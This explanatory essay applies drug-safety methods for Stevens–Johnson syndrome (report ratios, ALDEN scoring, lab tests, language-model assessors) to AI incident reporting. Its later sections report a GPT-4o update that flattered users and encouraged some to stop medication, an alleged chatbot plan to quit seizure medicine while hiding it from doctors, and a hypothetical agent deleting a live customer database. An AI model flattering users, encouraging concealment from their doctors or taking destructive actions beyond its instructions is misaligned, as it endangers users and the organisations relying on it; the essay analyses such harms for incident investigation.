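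A drug can be wrongly linked to a reaction because patients often take it with another drug that causes the reaction. VigiBase contained 512 reports of cough in patients taking the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide, when 455 were expected. Doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, which cause cough. After Fusaroli and colleagues excluded reports that mentioned ACE inhibitors, 322 remained, when 331 were expected. Valproate might be wrongly linked to SJS/TEN in the same way, since some patients take it with lamotrigine or carbamazepine, which can cause SJS/TEN.

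All of these measures treat reports as independent. If the 12 reports on the new drug described only four patients, each reported three times, its PRR would fall to 2.0 once the duplicates were removed, with a lower confidence limit below 1. Reports about different people can also have a common origin. VigiBase holds 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, in users of the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of these reports listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress, and that this combination almost never appeared elsewhere in the database. The reports probably came from a lawsuit. Excluding reports with that pattern left 67 reports of anhedonia, fewer than the 97 expected.

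Publicity can create a disproportion where no causal link exists. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. After a fraudulent, since-retracted paper claimed a link, there were 42 in 1999, against 0.4 expected. Reports of autism also became disproportionately common for other vaccines. A formula that uses only the totals cannot distinguish this from the discovery of a real reaction, but a graph of the ratio over time, with the publicity marked on it, often shows the difference.

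Analysts can reduce some of these errors by comparing similar reports, for instance by calculating a separate ratio for each age group. But narrowing the comparison can introduce new errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to cause heart damage, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure in its users, against 152 expected. Among serious reports alone, there are 261 against 291 expected, and the signal disappears. Reports on cancer patients are more likely to count as serious whatever the reaction, so the restriction removes a smaller share of pembrolizumab's reports of other reactions than of other drugs' reports. Fletcher and colleagues also used only serious and fatal reports, which may have distorted the ibuprofen ratios in either direction.

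### Reading the reports one by one

European regulators examine reports of SJS and TEN regardless of the statistics. Both conditions are on a list of designated medical events, which the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes as inherently serious and often caused by medicines. The list, which regulators use as a safety net, omits conditions that are common in the general population, such as heart attacks.

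For most reactions, a single report is weak evidence that any drug was responsible. But drugs cause most cases of TEN, so a reviewer can start by assuming that one of the patient's medicines was probably responsible. To work out which one, the reviewer looks at the dates, the other drugs and the patient's history, none of which the ratio takes into account.

A few detailed reports can be convincing even without disproportion. VigiBase has 31 reports of abnormal sensitivity to light in users of the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet reviewers at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, identified a signal in 2009 from the 16 cases available then. The cases came from eight countries, and in 15 of them montelukast was the only suspected drug. In four cases the sensitivity cleared up after the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when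 the patient started again.

The list of designated events may have changed less in practice than regulators hoped. Signals of these events have been based on only slightly fewer reports than other signals, and regulators have not communicated them noticeably sooner.

### What AI incident records would need

An AI version of this screening would need a standard vocabulary of harms, fields for the product and its version, and reports on many comparable products. Existing AI incident databases were built for other purposes. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the databases' entries cover any AI system anywhere, which allows little more than rough counts by type and severity. One entry they looked at concerned the New Orleans police's use of banned facial recognition software. The harm lay in the decision to use the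 software, so the entry does not help measure how often the software fails.

A vocabulary for AI harms would raise the same problem as the separate terms for SJS and TEN. A mother might report that a chatbot convinced her son that he was a prophet, a psychiatrist might report the same case as psychosis, and a journalist might call it a spiritual delusion. A small cluster could be missed if such reports were split across three headings, but putting everything under "mental health harm" could make a distinctive problem hard to find among hundreds of unrelated complaints.

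The version matters because providers can change a product overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Suppose a faulty version receives 100 reports, ten of which concern delusions, while the product's other versions receive 9,900 reports, of which 1% concern delusions. The PRR for the faulty version against the others is 10. If the reports give only the product's name, the product can only be compared as a whole with rival products. Delusions then make up 1.09% of its reports, and if they make up 1% of the reports on rival products, the PRR is 1.09.

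The hardest requirement to meet for AI systems is a wide range of comparable products. The method works for drugs because most of the thousands of other drugs do not cause the reaction in question, so their combined reports provide a baseline. There are few consumer chatbots, and some have far more users than others.

Suppose that one assistant accounts for 600 of the 1,000 reports in a database. If the database contains 20 reports of a certain harm, the expected number for that assistant is already 12. Even if all 20 reports concern it, the observed-to-expected ratio is 20/12, or 1.67. No number of reports can raise the ratio higher:

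highest possible ratio = 1 / (the product's share of all reports) = 1 / 0.6 = 1.67

An assistant with 60% of the reports could therefore never reach an observed-to-expected ratio of 2. The lower limit of the IC could still rise above zero, but only after roughly 20 reports, all about that assistant. A product with a tiny share of the database would need only three reports.

The PRR and ROR avoid this ceiling because they leave the product out of the comparison group, but they then depend on the very few reports about other products. If 19 of the 20 reports concern the large assistant and one concerns a rival, the PRR is 12.7. If the split is 17 to three, it is 3.8. Most of the drop from an alarming result to a moderate one comes from the two extra reports about other companies' products.

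Comparing chatbots with one another would not reveal a harm that they all cause equally, since every ratio would be one. Adding self-driving cars and hospital software to the database would raise the ratios, but mainly because cars cannot cause harm through conversation. An AI regulator could do better by keeping its own list of designated events and having reviewers read every report of one, whatever the ratio. The list should contain harms that seldom happen without an AI system, such as an agent making a payment that nobody authorised. Suicide would not qualify, because it often happens without AI, but a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged it might.

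### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a system designed for AI. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time and acts if it finds a pattern. The administrator could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government. A provider can fix the fault but may prefer to ignore it, while an outsider can publish or sue but knows little beyond the reports.

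Dai, Raji and colleagues base their main argument for combining reports on the GPT-4o episode. So many users posted examples of the same flattery on Twitter that the pattern was clear, and OpenAI reversed the update. Around the same time, people posted on Reddit about relatives who used ChatGPT and had severe delusions, but these appeared as separate personal stories, and no comparable response followed. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix. Still, without a proper reporting system, a fault could easily go unnoticed if it affects only a few people and doesn't make for popular posts.

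The proposal draws on a statistical method with some test results, but includes no trial of its own. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which compares groups of people using one system instead of comparing products. If men under 30 are 10% of users but submit 25% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 2.5. The method does not need many comparable products, so it could work for an assistant that dominates the market.

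The method rests on three assumptions. The administrator must know each group's share of users, so the method needs some exposure information, unlike the PRR. Reports must arrive independently. Groups must not differ too much in how readily they report. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average, then its risk is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Someone has to assume a value for b, because it cannot be estimated from the reports.

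The administrator can repeat the test after every report and still limit the overall chance of a false alarm. One version works like a gambler who starts with one dollar for each group and bets that the group is overrepresented by more than β. The test flags a group if its dollar grows to $290. If the group is not overrepresented by more than β, the bets are unfavourable on average, and the chance of the dollar ever reaching $290 is at most one in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

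Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried this on real American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2, the test picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before published studies had established the pattern. But the test used only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone would already have had to suspect it. The test also does not adjust for the fact that young men are more prone to myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine.

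A second trial used records of about 183,000 rejected mortgage applications at three large US lenders, with simulated complaints. The betting test correctly found groups that lenders had turned down unusually often despite healthy finances. It needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average with β at 1.2, and 4,600 to 16,400 with β at 1.8. That many complaints is realistic for discrimination by a bank, but not for a harm as rare as SJS/TEN, for which a regulator may have only three or four reports.

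Feedback on an AI product suggests that the assumption that reports are independent will often fail. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that writes up doctors' consultations at a large US hospital system. Doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 consultations. After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers used software to group the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions.

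The next largest group of comments, with 67, concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come mainly from one sleep specialist who commented often. An automatic alarm would have flagged a special weakness in sleep medicine, though the cause may only have been one unusually diligent doctor. The most active doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, while 415 of the 470 doctors wrote none. Some of those 415 may have corrected serious errors in their notes without telling anyone.

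## Judging whether a drug caused a skin reaction

Most people who develop SJS/TEN have been taking several drugs, so the drug named in a report may not be the cause. In *Abstracts from the 8th Drug Hypersensitivity Meeting (DHM)* (2018), Romar, Foreman and Divito reviewed 43 cases of TEN and the intermediate form at two Boston hospitals. Only three patients had been taking a single drug around the time of the reaction, and 29 had been taking four or more. No laboratory test can reliably identify which drug caused the reaction, so doctors and regulators use checklists to judge how likely each one is to be responsible, a process called causality assessment.

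Blaming a harmless drug or missing the one responsible can hurt the patient. Doctors recorded 17 of the 43 patients as allergic to two or more drugs, some of which were probably harmless and might have been useful later. They recorded another 23 as allergic to only one drug, although most of these patients had taken others that could plausibly have caused the reaction, and one patient died as a result.

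### General-purpose checklists

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre publish the WHO-UMC categories, which grade how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. A drug is a "certain" cause if the reaction began at a plausible time, has no other likely explanation, subsided when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and, where necessary, came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge). A "probable" cause does not need a rechallenge. The grade is "possible" if another drug or an illness could also explain the reaction, and the lowest grade is "unlikely". Two further categories are for reports with too little information.

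The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, has ten questions, each scored from −1 to +2. It rates the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, probable if 5 to 8, possible if 1 to 4, and doubtful if 0 or less.

Suppose a patient develops TEN after taking a drug already known to cause it, and nothing else could explain the reaction. The drug gets one point for earlier reports, two because the reaction followed the drug, two for the lack of another cause, and one for objective evidence of the reaction. The total is 6, which counts as "probable". If the patient had also taken another suspect drug, the two points for the lack of another cause would become −1, and the total would fall to 3, or "possible". Most patients have taken several drugs, so the scale will often rate a drug well known to cause TEN no higher than "possible".

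The other questions help little with SJS/TEN. Rechallenge could kill the patient. It could also wrongly clear the drug, since Mockenhaupt cites Finnish research from the 1970s in which the reaction did not always return. Rodríguez-Pérez, de las Vecillas and colleagues (2023), in *Tools for Etiologic Diagnosis of Drug-Induced Allergic Conditions*, explain that the general checklists were mainly designed for reactions that follow from a drug's normal action. The Naranjo scale therefore includes questions about whether the drug reached toxic levels in the blood and whether a higher dose made the reaction worse, but SJS/TEN does not depend on the dose in this way.

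Dechallenge is not much more informative. Once the skin has begun to die, stopping the drug does not quickly reverse the damage, and the skin takes one to three weeks to regrow. Doctors also stop every non-essential drug at once, so a recovery would not show which one caused the reaction. *A case report of Stevens–Johnson syndrome caused by omeprazole* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 51-year-old woman with liver failure who developed SJS on the day she left hospital. Her doctors stopped the two suspected drugs, omeprazole (for stomach acid) and a liver medicine, but the rash got worse until they gave her steroids on the fifth day. Omeprazole scored 2 on the Naranjo scale.

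### The ALDEN score

*ALDEN, an Algorithm for Assessment of Drug Causality in Stevens–Johnson Syndrome* (Sassolas, Haddad and colleagues, 2010) introduced a scoring system for this disease alone. An assessor scores every drug the patient took on six criteria. The points below are from the version that Canhão and colleagues reproduce. The "index day" is the day the reaction began.

| Criterion | Finding | Points |
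|---|---|---|
| Delay from first dose to index day | 5 to 28 days | +3 |
| | 29 to 56 days | +2 |
| | 1 to 4 days | +1 |
| | More than 56 days | −1 |
| | Drug started on the index day | −3 |
| Drug still in the body on the index day | Yes: the patient was still taking it, or had stopped less than five half-lives earlier | 0 |
| | Doubtful: stopped earlier than that, but with liver or kidney problems or a possible drug interaction | −1 |
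| | No: stopped earlier than that, with no such problem | −3 |
| Earlier or later exposure | SJS/TEN after the same drug | +4 |
| | SJS/TEN after a similar drug, or another reaction to the same drug | +2 |
| | Another reaction to a similar drug | +1 |
| | Unknown, or never exposed | 0 |
| | Took the drug before without any reaction | −2 |
| Dechallenge | Drug stopped, or unknown | 0 |
| | Drug continued without the patient getting worse | −2 |
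| The drug's known record ("notoriety") | High-risk drug | +3 |
| | Lower but proven risk | +2 |
| | Under suspicion | +1 |
| | Unknown, including all new drugs | 0 |
| | Studied, with no evidence of a link | −1 |
| Other causes | Another drug scores more than 3 on the first five criteria | −1 |

The total ranges from −12 to +10. A drug with 6 or more points is a "very probable" cause, 4 or 5 "probable", 2 or 3 "possible", 0 or 1 "unlikely", and anything below zero "very unlikely".

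A delay of 5 to 28 days scores the most points because the immune system usually needs time to react to a new drug. It can react much faster the second time, so if the patient has reacted to the same drug before, a delay of 1 to 4 days scores three points and a delay of 5 to 56 days scores only one. A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. After five half-lives, only about 3% of the drug is left, so it is unlikely to start a reaction.

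ALDEN avoids the main weaknesses of the general checklists. The patient doesn't have to take the drug again, although any accidental re-exposure counts. Stopping the drug adds no points, whether or not the patient recovers. The assessor subtracts points only if the patient kept taking the drug without getting worse, which is reasonable evidence that the drug was harmless.

### Two drugs started on the same day

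Suppose a man starts allopurinol and a newly approved drug on the same day, both for the first time. Twelve days later his skin begins to blister, and his doctors stop both.

| Criterion | Allopurinol | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 12 days | +3 | +3 |
| Still in the body | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier exposure: none | 0 | 0 |
| Dechallenge: both stopped | 0 | 0 |
| Known record | +3 | 0 |
| Subtotal | 6 | 3 |
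| Another drug above 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 6, very probable | 2, possible |

The patient's history is the same for both drugs, so the entire difference in their scores comes from allopurinol's reputation for causing these reactions. The new drug loses points for having no record, and loses more because allopurinol has one.

Without allopurinol, the new drug would score 3, which is still only "possible". That is the most any new drug can score in a patient who has never reacted to it or to a similar drug, and all three points come from the delay. Bégaud regarded more than three reports of TEN as a strong warning, but a regulator who counted only "probable" cases would count none of four such patients. If the regulator then placed the drug under suspicion, the facts about the patients would be the same, but each case would gain one point for the drug's record and become "probable".

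ALDEN is therefore better at identifying drugs already known to cause SJS/TEN than at discovering new causes. For an individual patient, this is usually the right priority. Suppose that allopurinol causes SJS/TEN in one new user in 10,000, and that one new drug in 100 is equally dangerous while the other 99 are harmless. Allopurinol is then 100 times as likely as the new drug to have caused the man's reaction, and his doctors should take that into account.

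The European data also suggest that when a patient has taken one of the drugs best known for causing these reactions, there is seldom another drug that is a likely cause. Mockenhaupt reports that in the EuroSCAR study, only two of the 56 patients who had recently started allopurinol had also taken another of the strongly associated drugs in the previous eight weeks. By contrast, 12 of the 19 patients who had taken a cephalosporin antibiotic had also taken one of the strongly associated drugs.

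A regulator looking for new causes needs a different rule, such as leaving out the points for reputation when reading reports on a new drug. Both drugs in the example would then score 3, which is accurate because nothing in the case separates them. The regulator could then look for patients who took the new drug without allopurinol or another drug known to cause the reaction. Designers of a similar checklist for AI systems would also have to decide whether to count reputation.

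Large collections of cases can partly overcome the problem. In the same set of meeting abstracts, Chen and colleagues applied ALDEN to 1,028 cases from eight Asian countries and territories and identified several new potential causes. One was strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug, which accounted for eight cases. A doctor who saw only one of these cases would have had much less reason to suspect the drug.

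Assessors can also disagree about a drug's reputation. Canhão and colleagues list ibuprofen among the drugs with a less strong association, which would add two points to its score. Mockenhaupt reports no increased risk for ibuprofen and related painkillers, which would subtract one. If a patient started ibuprofen 12 days before the reaction, the total is 5 ("probable") using Canhão's classification and 2 ("possible") using Mockenhaupt's. Someone has to keep ALDEN's drug lists up to date, and each update can change the verdict on old cases as well as new ones.

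### How well ALDEN performs

Sassolas and colleagues compared ALDEN with the general method that French drug safety centres use. They found a probable or very probable cause in 69 of 100 cases with ALDEN, and in 23 with the French method. They also rated 64% of the drugs very unlikely causes with ALDEN, and none with the French method. Identifying unlikely causes may be ALDEN's biggest practical advantage, because a patient who has taken six drugs needs to know which ones are safe. But the comparison does not show that ALDEN's ratings were correct, since nobody knew for certain which drugs had caused the 100 reactions.

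Sassolas and colleagues tested ALDEN by comparing its scores with EuroSCAR's estimates of each drug's risk, and found a strong correlation (r = 0.90). Some correlation was inevitable, because ALDEN's points for a drug's record come from epidemiological studies that include EuroSCAR. The test also covered only patients whose reaction began outside hospital. In a later European registry, about a third of cases began in hospital, where patients often take many drugs at once.

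Different assessors often reach different answers with the same checklist. In *Adverse drug reaction causality assessment tools for drug-induced Stevens-Johnson syndrome*, Goldman, Chung and colleagues (2019) had seven specialists review the records of ten real cases involving 30 drugs and score the drugs with ALDEN, the Naranjo scale and the Liverpool tool, a general-purpose flow chart. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.22 for ALDEN, 0.11 for Naranjo and 0.12 for Liverpool.

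They also compared the ratings with the opinion of one very experienced doctor who used no checklist. Their measure can be read as the chance that a tool ranks a drug the expert blamed above a drug the expert didn't blame, so random guessing would score 0.5. ALDEN scored 0.65 and the other two about 0.54. ALDEN's high ratings were much more reliable than its low ones. The expert agreed with 86% of the 36 "very probable" ratings but only 56% of the "unlikely" ones.

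The study was too small to prove that ALDEN is more consistent than the others. Goldman and colleagues estimated that proving it would take about 250 cases. The expert may also have been wrong about some of the drugs. Still, seven specialists with identical records should have agreed more often than they did. Real reports usually contain less information than those records.

One uncertain date can change a drug's ALDEN category. Xu and colleagues gave omeprazole a score of 4, or "probable". Three of those points were for a delay of 5 to 28 days, but they also report that the reaction began one day after the patient took the drug. A one-day delay scores only one point, which would reduce the total to 2, or "possible". The patient may have already been taking omeprazole in hospital, in which case the higher score could be right.

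### Laboratory tests

A test on the patient's cells could avoid this circularity, because its result does not depend on the drug's reputation. In the lymphocyte transformation test, a laboratory mixes the patient's white blood cells with the suspected drug. If the cells multiply, the patient's immune system has probably developed a response to the drug.

Bellón and colleagues, also in the 2018 meeting abstracts, tested 49 drugs on cells from 23 Spanish patients who had recovered from SJS/TEN. The results partly matched the ALDEN scores:

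| | ALDEN: probable or very probable | ALDEN: lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reacted | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Cells did not react | 3 | 23 | 26 |
| Total | 17 | 32 | 49 |

The two methods agreed on 37 of the 49 drugs, and kappa was 0.50. The nine drugs in the upper middle box of the table are the most interesting for finding new causes, because the cells reacted to them even though ALDEN had given them low scores. Some of these results may be false alarms, and some of the drugs may be culprits that ALDEN missed, but there is no safe way to find out which.

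Other laboratories have had less success. *In Vitro Assays in Severe Cutaneous Adverse Drug Reactions* lists one study in which seven of 22 patients tested positive and another in which none of 12 did. None of the 20 people in the first study's comparison group tested positive. A positive result is therefore useful evidence that a drug caused the reaction, but a negative result does not rule the drug out.

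Patch tests, in which a doctor tapes a little of the drug to the skin, have a similar weakness. They are fairly safe, but *A Review of the Systemic Treatment of Stevens–Johnson Syndrome* cites a study in which only two of 22 patients with SJS/TEN reacted. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues report positive rates of 64% for carbamazepine and 20% for antibiotics. For a few drugs, including carbamazepine, genetic markers can also add to the evidence.

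### Cases with no identified drug

According to Mockenhaupt, investigators cannot identify a drug as the cause in at least a quarter of SJS/TEN cases. Other estimates range from 15%, in *A Review of the Systemic Treatment*, to a third, in *Tools to improve the diagnosis and management*. Nearly all of these patients had taken at least one drug, but many had been on the same medicines for months or years, which makes those medicines unlikely causes.

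Part of the variation probably comes from the threshold. Assessors usually require an ALDEN score of at least 4, and a new drug that was the only suspect would score 3. Some of the unexplained cases could therefore be reactions to drugs that nobody yet suspects, though we can't tell how many.

Infection is the main alternative explanation. *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, can produce a similar illness, especially in children. *Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis and Steven–Johnson Syndrome During the Postpartum Period* describes how doctors ruled it out in one patient. Mycoplasma usually causes sores in the mouth and on the genitals but affects little of the skin, and this patient had lost a lot of skin. She also had no antibodies to the bacterium and no sign of pneumonia on an X-ray.

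ALDEN cannot take such findings into account. Its sixth criterion is called "other causes", but an assessor deducts the point only for another drug. Allopurinol would still score 6 in a patient with proven mycoplasma pneumonia who started taking it 12 days before the reaction. Doctors without a checklist can make the same mistake. In the Boston study, 17 patients had an infection before their reaction, not counting those with cold-like symptoms that might have been the first signs of the reaction. Their doctors attributed all 17 cases to drugs.

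A drug can also be wrongly blamed when patients take it for the first symptoms of the disease, as may have happened in the British ibuprofen cases. Epidemiologists call this protopathic bias, and whether ALDEN corrects for it depends on which day the assessor chooses as the index day, when the reaction began. Suppose a woman develops a fever, starts the antibiotic amoxicillin the same day and begins to blister a week later. Amoxicillin gets two points for its record. If the assessor dates the reaction from the first blisters, the delay is seven days and amoxicillin scores 5 in total, or "probable". If the assessor dates it from the fever, the woman started the drug on the index day and it scores −1, or "very unlikely". But the fever might have been an ordinary infection, in which case the first score is the better one. Mockenhaupt warns that doctors often cannot tell whether a sore mouth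 or red eyes come from an infection or from the start of the skin reaction.

### Language models as assessors

Experts do not have time to assess every report in this way. The FDA's drug database alone received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Several groups have therefore tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do some of the work. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes the most recent test and summarises earlier work by Abate and colleagues (2025) and two studies by Heckmann and colleagues (2026).

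| Study | Method | Agreement with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues | General-purpose models with a World Health Organization checklist, on COVID-19 vaccine reports | Median per question: 71% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Heckmann and colleagues, first study | Biomedical models with the Naranjo scale | 63.3% on the final category |
| Heckmann and colleagues, second study | Naranjo scale, before and after adjusting how much randomness the model uses | 45.0% before, 72.0% after |
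| Lopez and colleagues | Four cooperating AI agents with the Naranjo scale | 79.4% on the final category |

The studies used different reports and methods, so the table is not a ranking. None of these systems used ALDEN.

MARCA, a system that Lopez and colleagues built in Copenhagen, uses four agents running on two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. One agent searches the medical literature, one checks the drug's label, one decides whether a doctor can observe the reaction, and one weighs the clinical details. A junior human assessor then read their output and assigned the Naranjo scores. The researchers compared these scores with experts' scores for 1,562 drug-reaction pairs in 215 FDA reports.

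The 79.4% agreement is less impressive given that the experts rated 867 of the pairs "doubtful", so always answering "doubtful" would have matched them 55.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.59. The experts rated only ten pairs "probable" and none "definite". The assessor using MARCA rated 28 pairs "probable", and the experts agreed on six of those. The results also depend heavily on a single patient, whose report supplied 371 of the pairs.

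The human role weakens the test further. A junior assessor also drafted the experts' scores, which a senior expert then reviewed. If this was the same junior assessor, as the description suggests, some of the agreement may only show that one person scored consistently.

MARCA performed worst on the question of alternative causes, which is also the hardest question in SJS/TEN. Agreement on it was 85.4%, but kappa was only 0.27. The assessor using MARCA gave a lower score than the experts for 205 pairs and a higher score for 23, so MARCA seems to have made other explanations look more likely. Lopez and colleagues point out that the experts were not necessarily right.

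Agreement on timing was 96.8%, largely because most reports lacked dates and both sides gave those reports zero points. Newer models would probably reason better about the evidence, but they could not supply a start date that nobody recorded. Without that date, an assessor cannot award ALDEN's points for the delay, which are the only points a new drug is likely to earn.

Automation could also strengthen the bias towards drugs already known to cause these reactions. MARCA's literature agent retrieves up to three articles on the drug and the reaction, but there may be none for the first cases after a new drug's launch. The Naranjo scale also gives a point for earlier reports of the reaction. A language model might be more useful for extracting dates, doses and other medicines from thousands of reports, so that a human reviewer could quickly find the few patients for whom a new drug is the only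 plausible cause.

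## Judging whether an AI system caused a harm

Investigators can ask the same questions about an AI system that doctors ask about a drug suspected of causing SJS/TEN, and some of the evidence is better. Logs can show exactly what an AI system did and when, whereas doctors often have to guess when a patient first took the drug. If an AI agent destroys a company's data, the logs can come close to proving that the agent did it. But if someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, a transcript can prove what the chatbot wrote, but not that the person would have lived without those conversations.

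### The drug questions applied to two AI harms

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot every day for eight months, increasingly about wanting to die, and then kills herself. In another case, a company asks an AI agent to delete some old test files, and the agent deletes the live customer database.

| Question | Drug and SJS/TEN | Chatbot and suicide | Agent and deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the reaction begin within weeks of the first dose? | Every message has an exact time, but a daily user's death will always follow a conversation closely | The log shows the command and the deletion seconds apart |
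| Presence | Was the drug still in the body? | Was she still using the chatbot, or still acting on something it had written? | Was the agent running, with permission to delete? |
| Dechallenge | Says little, because the damage continues after the patient stops the drug | Impossible after a death | Do the deletions stop when the company shuts the agent out? |
| Rechallenge | Too dangerous | A replay shows what the chatbot writes, not how a person responds | The company can run the agent again on a copy of the system |
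| Known record | Decades of studies for old drugs, none for new ones | Many alleged cases, few with an agreed cause | Earlier incidents with the same model and tools |
| Other causes | Other drugs, infection | Mental illness, bereavement, drugs, lack of sleep, other people | A bad instruction, an attacker, a faulty tool, an employee using the agent's account |

In the woman's case, the exact times are less useful than they seem, because anything that happens to a daily user, even an unrelated event such as a broken leg, happens within a day or so of a conversation. Timing is more informative for SJS/TEN because a patient starts a drug on a particular day. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes chatbot users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. An investigator would learn more from the order of events within the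 transcript, such as whether the woman first mentioned a plan before or after the chatbot encouraged her.

Presence is also harder to judge for an AI system than for a drug, because an idea's influence doesn't fade at a predictable rate. The woman could act on a chatbot's suggestion months after deleting the app.

An investigator can answer most of the questions about the deleted database from the log, if somebody kept it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator needs: activity logs, system details, and information about the tools the agent could use. Databases that collect incidents from the news contain none of these. Even a full log may not show why the agent deleted the wrong files. The model may have misinterpreted a clear instruction, the customer may have given it an unclear one, or an attacker may have planted text for the agent to read. Doctors rarely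 face this problem, because a drug company's customers don't alter the drug.

### Replay as a rechallenge

Giving TEN patients the suspected drug again (rechallenge) could kill them, but an investigator can send the same conversation to the same chatbot a thousand times without hurting anyone. Such a replay is only partly comparable to rechallenge, because it tests what the chatbot writes but not how that affects the user. For the agent, a replay on a copy of the company's system tests nearly the whole chain of events, because the harm itself happens on a computer.

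Doctors tried a replay in the best-known medical case. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. His blood bromide was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal, and his psychosis cleared up during three weeks of treatment.

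The doctors could not see the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the doctors did not know his wording or whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They suspected that the original answer had concerned other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. The evidence that bromide caused the psychosis is far stronger than the evidence that ChatGPT led him to eat it.

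Chatbots generate text partly at random, so replaying a conversation once proves little either way. If a harmful reply appears once in 1,000 runs, 100 replays have about a 10% chance of producing it. Even after 3,000 harmless replies, the rate of harmful ones could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three. If a million people sent similar messages, up to 1,000 of them could receive a harmful reply.

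Long conversations are harder to replay. The woman's messages depended on the chatbot's earlier replies, so a fresh conversation would soon take a different course. An investigator can instead keep the real conversation fixed up to a certain point and generate just the next reply many times. This works only if the investigator also has everything else that shaped the original reply, including the chatbot's memory of other conversations, the provider's hidden instructions and any changes made by a business customer. Outside researchers usually use a model through a programming interface, which may lack some of the app's instructions and safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares replies from programming interfaces and apps partly for this reason.

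The model may also have been changed or withdrawn. Providers sometimes update models without telling users, and they withdraw old versions. After that, only the provider can run an exact replay, and only if it kept a copy. A replay on the current version could produce a safe answer that the dead woman never saw.

If a reliable transcript already proves what the chatbot wrote, a replay is more useful for finding the faulty part. Balendran and colleagues proposed doing this by removing components one at a time. If the agent deletes the live database in 30 of 100 runs with the customer's own instructions and in none of 100 runs without them, those instructions are very likely part of the cause. No test on a patient can separate the causes of TEN this clearly.

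### A human decision between output and harm

A chatbot's advice usually does harm only if someone follows it, whereas a drug acts on the body whatever the patient believes about it. Judging whether a chatbot caused a harm therefore also requires judging whether the person acted because of its advice.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). The medicine, lamotrigine, can cause SJS/TEN, so patients sometimes have good reason to stop it under a doctor's supervision. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the parents' claim as one of practising medicine without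 a licence.

If the allegations are true, her decision to follow the plan does not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause. The plan contributed to her death if she would otherwise have kept taking the drug or stopped it more safely, but not if she had already decided to stop and would have done so in the same way. The transcript might show which is more likely, for example by whether she asked if she should stop or only how to.

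OpenAI's response to the bromide case concerned responsibility more than cause. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the service is not for diagnosing or treating illness and that users should not rely on its output alone. Those terms may be relevant to a court deciding who should pay, but they don't help determine whether the man would have bought bromide without asking ChatGPT. Drug safety reviewers similarly separate cause from responsibility when a patient takes the wrong dose, since the drug still caused the injury.

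*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 AI incidents, also separates these questions. Its coders recorded whether the harm arose from the system's own output or from how people used it and, separately, whether the use fitted the provider's intended purpose. When someone misused the system, they noted whether that was the deploying organisation, the user or an outsider. Harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide is still hard to classify, because both the chatbot's words and the user's reliance on them contribute to it.

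### The background rate of suicide

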